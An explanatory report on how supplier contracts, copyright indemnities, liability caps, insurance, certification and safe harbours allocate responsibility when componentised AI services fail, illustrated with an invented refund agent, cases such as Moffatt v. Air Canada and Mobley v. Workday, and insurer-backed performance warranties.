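# How certification, insurance, warranties and safe harbours move responsibility for AI services

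## How responsibility for an AI service can be divided and moved

Few businesses build an AI service alone. A company that wants software to answer customers or decide refunds usually buys a finished product from one firm. That firm rents the underlying model from another, runs it on a cloud company's computers and connects it to data and tools from several more suppliers. The result is a componentised AI service, meaning one built from parts that different firms supply. When it fails and someone loses money or is injured, supplier contracts, insurance policies, certificates and statutes determine whom the victim can sue, who ends up paying and who has to prevent the next failure. These instruments are far older than AI, and they are hard to apply to such a service mainly because its makers often cannot tell which part went wrong.

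### The firms in the chain

The model provider supplies the AI model that others build on. The agent vendor builds a finished product on a rented model and sells it to businesses. The deployer is the business that uses the service with its own customers or staff. The fourth main party is the person affected by the service, who usually has not chosen any of its components. Cloud hosts, data suppliers and makers of connecting software play supporting roles, and one company can fill several roles at once.

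Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call a firm "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work; the firm that receives them is "downstream". Starting from 36 model providers, they searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The map omits private deals and is densest around the large model providers where the search began, so it probably undercounts small suppliers further from them.

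The idea of AI as an assembly of services predates today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could arrive as many services, each performing a bounded task, and that specialised providers could be combined into complex services, with some providers only coordinating the others. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. He was writing about the safety of very capable AI, not about who pays for errors such as a wrong refund.

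*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) starts from the older "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The contributors are now often spread across separate companies, each of which controls its own component while others build on it. A firm can usually identify the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those companies deal with. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a firm can see the "accountability horizon".

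### An invented example: the refund agent

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to decide refund requests. The agent handles 200,000 requests a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong, or 1,000 errors. Each error costs $80, so the expected loss is $80,000 a year. The retailer, as deployer, pays the agent vendor $120,000 a year, and the vendor pays the model provider $30,000. Some errors are refunds to people who had no right to them, which lose the retailer money, and others are refusals of valid refunds, which give the customer a claim.

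The prices limit who can absorb the loss. The model provider's whole fee is well under half the loss. The vendor keeps $90,000 after paying for the model, and covering every error would leave it $10,000 for staff, hosting and profit. A vendor that promises to cover every error therefore needs a higher price, a limit on what it owes, or insurance.

### Four meanings of responsibility

Responsibility for the refund agent can mean four different things. The first is the duty to take care, which involves testing the agent, watching it and limiting what it can do. The second is legal liability to the victim, which determines whom the customer can successfully sue. The third is the final cost, which falls on whoever is out of pocket once all the firms and insurers have settled with each other. The fourth is the duty to find out what went wrong, tell those affected and correct it.

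Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, similarly distinguish between halting a harm (which they call "recourse"), correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. From here on, this report uses "recourse" as commercial law does, to mean the right of a party that has paid a victim to recover the money from another party at fault.

Private contracts are the easiest way to move the final cost. Under English law, the parties to an AI contract are free to allocate risk, set performance standards and limit liability, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*. The article summarises a statement on AI harms that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an initiative backed by the Ministry of Justice, published in July 2026. The statement does not bind the courts, but it carefully sets out how existing English law would probably apply.

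Liability to the victim is much harder to shift. A contract between the retailer and the vendor normally cannot take away the rights of a customer who never signed it. The retailer can try to limit its liability in its terms of sale, but the law restricts such terms, and European product liability law bars using them against injured people.

An organisation often also keeps its duty to take care when somebody else does the work. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the Taskforce's example of an NHS Trust, a public hospital body, that uses another company's AI diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the Trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps, because a hospital's duty to keep patients safe is "non-delegable". It would then have to seek a contribution towards the cost from the developer under a 1978 statute. Most retailers don't owe their customers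 such a strict duty, but they still have to take reasonable care in choosing and supervising a supplier.

A contract can also assign the duty to explain and repair, for instance by requiring the vendor to keep logs and fix faults within a week, but it cannot give the vendor the ability to do so. A vendor that rents its model cannot retrain it. Cobbe and colleagues note that customers of AI services typically lack access to the models and often lack information about how the provider trained and tested them, while providers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service.

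### Five instruments

Certification is a statement by a body other than the seller that a product or organisation meets a written standard. An auditor compares evidence, such as test results and company procedures, with the standard's requirements. In accreditation, a higher body approves the certifier or auditor. A certificate alone moves none of the four kinds of responsibility. A retailer that buys a certified agent still owes its customers the same care, though the certificate may help it prove that it chose its supplier sensibly. A certificate has more effect when something else depends on it, such as a purchase contract, an insurance policy or a statutory defence. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models an AI agent operating inside a user's online account. In the model, the platform may shut out an uncertified agent but may not refuse a certified one merely because it is automated,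 so certification moves control over access. The paper's simulations are illustrative rather than estimates from real disputes.

A warranty is a seller's promise that a product has a stated quality, and that the seller will provide a remedy if it does not. Suppose the vendor warrants that the refund agent will get no more than 0.5% of requests wrong, and the rate turns out to be 0.8%. The agent has made 600 more errors than the warranty allows, and they cost $48,000. Depending on the remedy, the vendor pays that sum, refunds part of its fee or repairs the agent. A warranty moves some of the final cost from buyer to seller, and can also move the duty to repair. It does not affect the customer's claim against the retailer, and the retailer still bears the cost of the 1,000 errors within the promised rate.

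An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses from a stated kind of claim. If a customer sues the retailer over a wrongly refused refund and the vendor has indemnified such claims, the retailer remains the defendant, but the vendor covers its losses. How much the vendor pays depends on the wording, the vendor's solvency and any liability cap, a contract term that limits how much one party can recover from the other. An application developer may accept liability to its customers but be unable to get matching terms from the model provider. It then has to cover the difference itself, a position A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle".

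An insurer collects premiums from many policyholders and pays the stated losses of the few who suffer them. Liability insurance pays what a policyholder owes to others. It moves the final cost to the insurer, but the policyholder remains legally liable and still has a duty to take care. After paying, the insurer may take over the policyholder's right to recover the money from a supplier at fault. Affirmative coverage expressly includes stated AI losses, while silent coverage extends to AI losses only because the wording neither includes nor excludes them. An exclusion removes a stated kind of loss from coverage. Insurers can spread losses that strike policyholders independently, but they have far more trouble with correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once because of a shared cause. For example, if 500 retailers rely on the same model and an update breaks it, all 500 claim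 at the same time.

A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields a party from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. It is often an affirmative defence, which defeats or reduces a claim once the defendant proves those conditions. Only a legislature or another body with legal authority can create one that binds people who haven't agreed to it. If a statute protected any retailer that tested its refund agent every year against a published standard, a retailer that complied would no longer be liable to the customer who lost $80. The customer would bear that loss unless they could recover it from the vendor. The conditions also shape the duty to take care in practice, since firms will do what earns the protection and may do little more. Some safe harbours block only government penalties, so victims can still bring private claims.

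### What happens to the incentive to take care

Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to prevent a loss when someone else will bear it. Suppose the invented retailer could halve its errors, and so prevent $40,000 of losses, by paying staff $25,000 a year to review doubtful decisions. An uninsured retailer would pay for the reviews. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the retailer would bear the $25,000 expense of the reviews but the insurer would get the $40,000 saving. Generous warranties and indemnities weaken a buyer's incentive in the same way.

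In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists the usual remedies. Insurers can leave policyholders with part of each loss, price each policyholder's risk separately, monitor conduct, attach conditions to cover and refuse claims from those who break them. Leaving policyholders with part of each loss may not be enough on its own. In the example, the retailer would have to keep more than 62.5% of every loss before the staff review paid for itself, and few buyers would want such a policy. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea that insurers can make AI safer, and scholars dispute how often insurers reduce harm overall.

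Adverse selection is the tendency of higher-risk customers to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from lower-risk ones. Suppose half of all retailers expect losses of $80,000 a year and the other half, with badly configured agents, expect $240,000. An insurer that cannot tell the two groups apart must charge everyone at least $160,000 to break even. Many careful retailers will decline to pay twice their expected loss. As they leave, the average loss among the remaining customers and the premium both rise towards $240,000. A certificate or audit can help if it separates careful firms from careless ones.

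Firms with few assets can have weak incentives to prevent harm even without insurance. Suppose the agent vendor owns $500,000 and faces a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $100,000, so a precaution that removed the risk for $20,000 would be worth buying. But the vendor can lose no more than its $500,000, so its own expected loss is only $5,000 and it has no financial reason to spend the $20,000. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". Its indemnities are also worth no more than its assets, however broad their wording.

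Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of this effect, and one that found improvement after insurance became compulsory. Compulsion matters because a firm has little to gain from insuring against debts it could never pay. Once it must buy cover, a premium that reflects its conduct makes it pay now for the risk of a later loss. In theory, a nearly insolvent firm may even take too much care, because the money it spends on precautions might otherwise have gone to its victims, which in a sense makes care cheaper for the firm. Trout accepts this but notes that it matters less as accidents become rarer, and rare, very large losses are the ones that most often exceed a firm's assets.

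### The party best placed to prevent the loss

A common principle in the economics of law is that liability should fall on the party best placed to prevent the loss, usually the one that can do so most cheaply. Suppose the vendor could halve the refund errors by spending $10,000 on better testing, while the retailer would have to spend $25,000 on staff review to do the same. Under this principle, the vendor should bear the loss. If the law put the loss on the retailer instead, the retailer could still pay the vendor to do the testing. A customer who has never heard of the vendor can't make that kind of agreement, so it matters whom the law makes liable to begin with.

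In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this principle to the whole chain. They would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. They argue that model developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while users know their own purposes but may not know those weaknesses. Placing the whole burden on either would make it responsible for things outside its knowledge and control. They would still keep primary responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI. Microsoft, a large upstream supplier, funded the research, which does not refute the argument but is relevant when judging where it places the main burden.

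The principle assumes that someone can tell what failed. Suppose the refund agent starts rejecting valid claims. The retailer may have uploaded an outdated returns policy, the vendor may have changed the agent's instructions, the model provider may have updated the model, or a delivery company's data feed may have stopped recording returned parcels. A different party was best placed to prevent each of these failures, but the customer sees the same rejected claim in all four cases.

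Several features of these systems make the cause hard to find. Each firm in the chain can add a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), and *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each sees only its own contribution. Hopkins and colleagues explain that different inputs can produce the same output, so tracing backwards from the output may not help either. Sometimes no single part is faulty, because components that passed their separate tests can fail in combination. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that when agents from different companies deal with each other, failures can occur that no single organisation's controls can reach. In such a case there may be no "best placed" party until someone sets up a shared means of control.

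English courts ordinarily ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's breach. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) predicts that establishing who controlled or influenced an AI output will be harder than in conventional technology deals. Claims therefore tend to fall on the firms nearest the victim. The Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable uses, which leaves application developers and deployers more exposed. The UK government had earlier acknowledged, as Pinsent Masons reported, that businesses using AI may be "on the hook" for risks that arise further up the chain and that they cannot fully understand or mitigate.

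Courts have ways of dealing with missing proof. In one line of personal injury cases where science could not establish the exact cause, they held it was enough that the defendant had materially increased the risk, but they have not extended that approach beyond personal injury. More practically, according to A&O Shearman's account of the Taskforce's statement, a judge may draw inferences or treat a claimant's evidence more generously when the defendant's failure to keep records contributed to the uncertainty. That would put the refund agent's vendor at a disadvantage if it had no log of what changed on Monday.

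## Supplier contracts and copyright indemnities

When an AI service gives a customer wrong information, the customer usually has a claim against the business that offered the service, whoever built it. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a reduced bereavement fare from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied within a week, but the airline refused the reduced rate. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading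 words".

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, took the airline to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers otherwise applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a business to take reasonable care that its statements to customers are accurate. Air Canada had not done so, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

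The decision does not bind the courts, and an airline that had prepared better might have fared better. Air Canada said that its terms of carriage protected it but never filed the relevant ones, so Rivers had no contractual defence to weigh. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. That hardly affects the reasoning, since Rivers treated a chatbot and a static page alike. Moffatt also did not have to find out who had built the chatbot. If an outside supplier was at fault, it was up to Air Canada to recover the money under whatever contract it had signed.

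### When the victim sues the vendor

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are trying to hold a software vendor liable instead of the businesses that used its product. Workday sells personnel software, including tools that screen applications. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform. Every employer turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

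American employment discrimination law mainly targets employers, so Mobley needed a legal basis for suing their supplier, Workday. He argued that Workday was an employment agency, but Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, found nothing to show that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In July 2024 she accepted his other argument, that Workday could be the employers' "agent". Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, and the age and disability statutes have parallel provisions. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday's software the traditional work of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The judge saw no distinction in the statutes between delegating this work to a program and delegating it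 to a person. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley continue with claims of "disparate impact", meaning that a practice which looks neutral disadvantages a protected group.

The difficulty with this theory is that an agent normally acts under the control of the party that appointed it, yet employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang replies that a right of control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers can turn features off, reconfigure them, overrule individual results or end the contract. He would apply the theory only to vendors whose software carries weight in the decision, not to a company that supplies only a searchable database. Chang is arguing for liability, and higher courts have yet to test the theory. In July 2026 the court refused Workday permission for an early appeal on the age claim, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory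 Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

Lin went further in June 2026, when she rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination statute could not make it liable if the statute did not make the employer liable. Lawyers on an episode of Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explained that a firm acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct. Workday responded in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its tools make no hiring decisions and consider only job qualifications.

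No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* of May 2025 allowed Mobley and four other plaintiffs over forty to notify similar applicants, who could then join the age claim. More than 15,000 have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that each employer chooses and configures the features, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

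If the applicants win, Workday will owe money to people who are not parties to its contracts with employers, so a liability cap in those contracts will not limit their claims. The agency theory would add Workday as a defendant without releasing the employers. But the theory depends on statutes that expressly mention agents. A shopper who loses $80 because of a wrong refund decision has no such statute to rely on and would normally have to claim against the retailer, as Moffatt did against the airline.

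### What a model provider promises its business customers

A business that has to pay a victim will look to its suppliers for the money, but their contracts often entitle it to little. In its standard business agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", meaning its published descriptions of them, but otherwise supplies them "as is". It does not promise that the output will be accurate or that defects will be corrected, and it makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether the output suits the customer's purpose. So if the invented refund agent ran on these terms and got 0.8% of requests wrong, the model provider would not have broken its warranty unless it had promised greater accuracy in its documentation.

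The customer's main protection against a harmful update is the right to leave. If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI will notify the customer, which then has five business days to give thirty days' notice of termination. An update that changes how the model interprets returns policies, without materially reducing its functions, might not trigger this right. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make customers using its own agent products responsible for the agent's actions and for supervising it appropriately.

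The May 2025 agreement caps each party's total liability at the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities or the customer's unpaid bills. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions from the January 2026 version. A separate clause bars claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. That clause exempts breaches of confidentiality and of OpenAI's security commitments, but the cap does not. After a data leak, a customer might therefore be able to claim for more kinds of loss but still recover no more than a year's fees, unless it could prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

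OpenAI and its customers indemnify each other. OpenAI covers claims that its services infringe somebody's intellectual property. The customer covers OpenAI against outside claims related to the customer's own applications and content, or to use that breaks the agreement. Outside intellectual property, then, the small vendor protects the much larger model provider. If a shopper sued the provider over a decision by the refund agent, for example, the vendor would have to pay the provider's legal costs and any damages. The cap would not limit that payment because it does not apply to indemnities.

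In March 2025, TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, and Stanford's CodeX centre found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. Only 17% of the contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation. By that measure, OpenAI's standard terms are more generous than most. Large buyers can negotiate better terms, and some suppliers offer performance guarantees backed by insurers, but a small vendor will often have to accept the published ones.

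### How a copyright indemnity works

Generative models can reproduce protected material from their training data, and a business that publishes the result may face a copyright claim. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants against such claims and to pay any judgment or settlement, provided they used the product's guardrails and content filters. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within about four months.

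Suppose the refund agent sends a shopper an explanation that reproduces several paragraphs from a consumer magazine's guide to returns. The magazine's publisher sues the vendor, claiming that the vendor's use or distribution of the output infringes copyright. This claim triggers the indemnity in OpenAI's current terms. The vendor must promptly notify OpenAI in writing, cooperate, and let OpenAI control the defence and any settlement. OpenAI then pays what the vendor owes the publisher, including legal fees, without a cap. It does not pay the vendor's own costs of rewriting the agent's messages, because the indemnity covers only sums payable to an outside party.

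OpenAI lists six situations in which the output indemnity does not apply:

- The customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output infringed or was likely to.
- They disabled, ignored or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature that OpenAI provides.
- Someone modified or transformed the output, or used it in combination with products that did not come from OpenAI.
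- The customer or its users had no right to use the input, or the files with which they fine-tuned the model, to generate the output.
- The claim concerns trademarks and arises from using the output in trade.
- The infringing material came from a third party's offering.

OpenAI also gives no indemnity for beta services or for synthetic voices that customers create from text prompts. The clause on filters does not name particular settings, so a careful vendor would keep every relevant filter on and record this. Otherwise it could lose the indemnity if an engineer switched off a filter to make the agent respond faster.

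For a service built from several firms' parts, the exclusion for combined products could matter most. The refund agent combines the model's output with the vendor's software, the retailer's order records and a delivery company's data. Read literally, the exclusion could remove protection from almost any product of this kind. A narrower reading would apply it only when the combination caused the infringement, but OpenAI's wording does not clearly support that. OpenAI's separate indemnity for the services themselves excludes claims only "to the extent arising from" a combination, and the output indemnity lacks this qualification. A vendor with bargaining power would benefit from asking for the same words in the output indemnity.

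The protection also belongs to OpenAI's customer, here the vendor. If the publisher sues the retailer, the retailer needs a similar promise from the vendor. That promise may be broader than the one OpenAI made to the vendor, in which case the vendor would pay the difference.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often customers use these indemnities. OpenAI's agreement requires private arbitration of disputes and forbids either party to make public statements about it without the other's written consent. An infringement suit would normally be public, but the public might never learn that a model provider was paying for the defence. A lack of reported payments would therefore be weak evidence that no customer had made a claim.

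### Why suppliers cover copyright more readily than wrong answers

Model providers choose the training data and build the output filters. Their customers have little control over either, so the provider is usually best placed to prevent infringement. The harm from inaccurate output depends much more on how the customer uses the model. The same wrong statement about a delivery date may be harmless in a draft that an employee reads, but cost $80 if an AI agent relies on it to decide a refund on its own. A provider that sells the same model to thousands of businesses can't easily know which use it is covering.

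Wrong answers are also far more frequent than copyright claims. The refund agent makes 1,000 errors a year, which cost far more than the model provider's whole fee, while most of its messages will never attract a copyright owner's attention. Covering errors would also weaken the retailer's incentive to review doubtful decisions, as in the earlier example of moral hazard. A copyright indemnity weakens customers' incentives less, because they can do little to prevent infringement beyond leaving the filters on.

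Providers also have an interest in these lawsuits. A ruling that a customer infringed copyright by using a model's output could expose the provider and its other customers to similar claims. A provider that controls the defence can choose the lawyers and decide whether to settle. It gets no comparable benefit from defending a retailer's refund decision.

### Dividing a $2 million loss

Suppose the model causes a data leak in the refund service by sending shoppers' personal details to the wrong people. The resulting claims and repair work cost the retailer $2 million. The vendor and the model provider have each broken a contractual promise. The retailer's contract with the vendor and the vendor's contract with the model provider each cap liability at one year's fees, and no exception to the caps applies.

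The retailer can recover $120,000 from the vendor and bears the other $1.88 million. The vendor recovers $30,000 from the model provider, so its net loss is $90,000. The model provider, whose component failed, therefore pays 1.5% of the total loss, while the retailer, which did not build the model and cannot alter it, pays 94%.

The table compares this result with three variations.

| Situation | Retailer bears | Vendor bears | Model provider bears |
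|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both caps equal a year's fees | $1,880,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Same caps, but the model provider broke no promise | $1,880,000 | $120,000 | $0 |
| Vendor's cap is $1 million, but it owns only $500,000 | $1,470,000 | $500,000 | $30,000 |
| A $2 million copyright claim, with uncapped indemnities at both levels | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 |

The second case may be more realistic under terms like OpenAI's. Whatever the liability cap, the vendor must still prove that the provider broke the contract. If the provider promised only that the model would match its documentation, and it did, the vendor cannot recover anything.

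In the third case, the retailer has negotiated a much higher cap on the vendor's liability. The vendor owes it $1 million under the contract, but can pay only its own $500,000 and the $30,000 it receives from the model provider. The retailer therefore gets $530,000, and the vendor is insolvent. A&O Shearman called the vendor's position the "squeezed middle", and raising the cap only in the retailer's contract makes it worse. The retailer would be better protected if the vendor also had insurance, or if the model provider accepted a higher cap.

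These figures concern only the settlement between the firms, since the caps do not bind the shoppers whose details leaked.

### Whether indemnities lower the risk

An indemnity can reduce harm if it gives the party that pays a reason to prevent that harm. Suppose the refund agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, and the model provider could remove the risk by spending $5,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, so the precaution is worth buying. If the loss would come from a copyright judgment under an uncapped indemnity, the provider faces the whole $20,000 and has good reason to spend the $5,000. If it would come from a data leak under the capped contracts, the provider's expected cost is only $300, while the vendor's is $900 and the retailer's is $18,800.

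Providers have other reasons to prevent leaks, including their reputation and the risk of losing customers. One improvement to a model can protect many businesses. But if 500 retailers used the same model on the same terms, the provider would bear just 1.5% of their combined losses. The retailers could in theory pay for the improvement themselves, but they have no contract with the model provider and would have to organise 500 separate contributions.

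The conditions on a copyright indemnity can also reduce risk. A customer that would lose its protection by turning off a filter will probably leave it on, much as a policyholder keeps an alarm working when the insurance requires it. The exclusion for infringement that the customer should have known about likewise gives the customer a reason to act on warnings. For an agent vendor, the exclusion for combined products only returns the cost to the vendor without reducing risk, because the vendor cannot avoid combining the model with other software.

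The argument that indemnities reduce infringement relies on suppliers' incentives. To test it, researchers would need counts of infringing outputs from before and after a supplier offered an indemnity, and suppliers have little commercial reason to publish those counts. Even if infringement fell, the indemnity might not be the cause, because a supplier facing its own copyright lawsuits would want better filters anyway.

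Caps leave the retailer with a strong incentive to limit the damage. It cannot retrain the model, but it can decide what information the agent may see. If keeping payment and address records away from the agent would cut the cost of a leak from $2 million to $200,000, the retailer's share would fall from $1.88 million to $80,000. The vendor and the model provider would pay $90,000 and $30,000 either way, so their contracts give them no financial reason to make a large leak smaller.

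## Performance warranties backed by insurers

An insurer can back an accuracy guarantee that a small vendor could not afford to honour alone. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, wrote its first AI policy in 2018 for a fraud-detection model, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It now sells this cover as aiSure. Armilla, a Toronto startup, launched a rival warranty in September 2023, backed by the insurers Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer (Armilla, 2023).

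### Who buys the cover and who gets the money

In the version of aiSure for sellers, the vendor buys the policy and guarantees its customer a level of performance, for example that a model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If the model falls short, the vendor owes the customer compensation, which Munich Re covers. The customer can then recover more than the vendor's assets are worth if the policy limit is high enough. Another version covers a business's own losses from using AI, so the same firm buys the policy and receives the payment. Munich Re gives the example of a bank that wants to replace its property valuers with its own model.

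Nobody has to sue or prove carelessness for this cover to pay out. Michael Berger, who then led Munich Re's AI insurance team, said in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024) that it pays either for each error or when the error rate crosses a threshold, whatever the cause. The insurer takes on the vendor's promise by writing the same threshold into the policy. Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer that offers up to €15 million of aiSure cover, does this for each customer, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. For example, a vendor might promise to value properties within 10% of the sale price or to detect 95% of manufacturing defects.

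Armilla's warranty can cover the buyer directly. In One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024), the purchaser of the model is the named insured. The purchaser first notifies the vendor and gives it time to fix the fault, then claims from Armilla. The warranty has no deductible, but Armilla pays no more than the model's annual cost. The premium is 3% to 5% of the subscription, and Armilla's assessment of the model costs another $10,000 to $20,000. For the invented refund agent, which has a $120,000 fee, the retailer would pay a premium of $3,600 to $6,000 for at most $120,000 of cover.

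The publicly named customers sell varied products. Barkr values luxury goods that borrowers pledge as collateral and pays the difference if a valuation is wrong; Munich Re's *aiSure™* covers that promise. BUDDI AI, an early Armilla customer, guarantees hospitals that it will automatically code over 70% of patient charts each month at 95% accuracy. TWAICE estimates the health of electric-vehicle batteries and guarantees its estimates to within 2%. If an estimate is off by more than that, the guarantee pays eight times the price of the analysis, according to Batteries News' *TWAICE guarantees the accuracy of the analytics results*. Carrier Management (2022) reported the payout as eight times the price of the battery, probably by mistake.

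### From a metric to a payment

The vendor and the insurer first have to agree on what counts as an error. That is fairly easy for a property valuation, which can be compared with the eventual sale price, but a refund decision has no comparable check. They might define an error as a decision that a trained reviewer would reverse when applying the retailer's written policy. For generative models, Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* recommends evaluating a single specified task, with clear limits on the inputs and a precise definition of false information.

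The insurer then needs results on held-out data, meaning cases that the developer did not use to train the model. A larger sample gives stronger evidence of a low error rate. If reviewers check 200 past refund requests and find one error, the agent appears to have an error rate of 0.5%, but an agent with a true error rate of 1% would do at least that well about 40% of the time. If they check 2,000 requests and find ten errors, the observed rate is the same, but that chance falls to about 1%. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023) lists further checks that Munich Re makes, including stress tests and comparisons of performance over time and between subsets of the data.

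The threshold is normally above the expected error rate. Errors at the expected rate are a regular running cost, so if they were insured, the insurer would mostly be returning the premium as claim payments. The refund agent's expected rate is 0.5%, so a threshold of 1% leaves some room for ordinary variation.

Somebody must keep measuring the error rate after the sale. The retailer could ask reviewers to recheck a random sample of refund requests each month. Complaints would be a poor substitute, since shoppers who receive refunds they aren't entitled to have little reason to complain. The contract should settle who draws the sample and who judges it, because the retailer gains from every recorded error while the insurer loses. If the measured rate crosses the threshold, the agreed formula determines the payment.

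### Calculating the premium

Suppose the refund agent's vendor promises to pay $80 for every error beyond 1% of requests, up to $250,000 a year, and buys insurance to cover those payments. The agent handles 200,000 requests, so payments start after 2,000 errors.

| Error rate | Errors | Total loss | Warranty pays | Retailer bears |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
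| 1% | 2,000 | $160,000 | $0 | $160,000 |
| 2% | 4,000 | $320,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| 3% | 6,000 | $480,000 | $250,000 | $230,000 |

The insurer thinks there is a 10% chance of a year at 3% and expects no payment otherwise. In the bad year, the 4,000 excess errors cost $320,000, but the cap limits the payment to $250,000. The expected payout is therefore 10% of $250,000, or $25,000. The insurer adds a loading for its costs, its profit and the possibility that its estimate is wrong. With a loading of 60%, the calculation is:

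Premium = expected payout × (1 + loading) = $25,000 × 1.6 = $40,000

That is a third of the vendor's fee, so the vendor would probably have to raise its price. The result also depends heavily on the 10% estimate. If the true chance were 20%, the expected payout would be $50,000 and the insurer would lose money even before its own costs. Armilla's sample prices imply a lower chance of a payout. A premium of 5% of the subscription, for cover equal to the whole subscription, can pay for claims only if fewer than one warranty in twenty pays out in full each year.

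Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the chance of a loss, as Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for the industry, suggests using performance tests instead. Its outline formula multiplies the probability of a loss by its severity and the amount of use, then adjusts for the system, the sector and the risk of many losses at once. Unlike claims records, which may cover models that nobody uses any more, tests measure the current system.

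Berger reported two kinds of claim. In one, a fraud model happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data contained. In the other, the underlying data changed, the client's monitoring didn't detect it, and the client took a couple of months to restore the model's performance. He gave no amounts. For the refund agent, bad luck is the smaller danger. If its errors are independent and its true rate stays at 0.5%, chance will rarely move the yearly count of 1,000 errors by more than about 100, so a year with 6,000 would mean that something had changed.

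### Pricing from records of an agent's behaviour

A warranty works best when an AI service makes many similar decisions that can be counted. An agent that edits software or moves money may do a different task every time, and one bad action can cost more than a thousand wrong refunds. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each task from its trace, the log of what the agent did.

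The method scores every action mainly by whether anyone can undo it. Reading a file scores zero, while permanently deleting one scores high. The score also depends on how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, when the action occurs and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. A formula turns the scores into a probability of loss. The expected claim is this probability multiplied by the customer's likely loss, after any deductible and limit.

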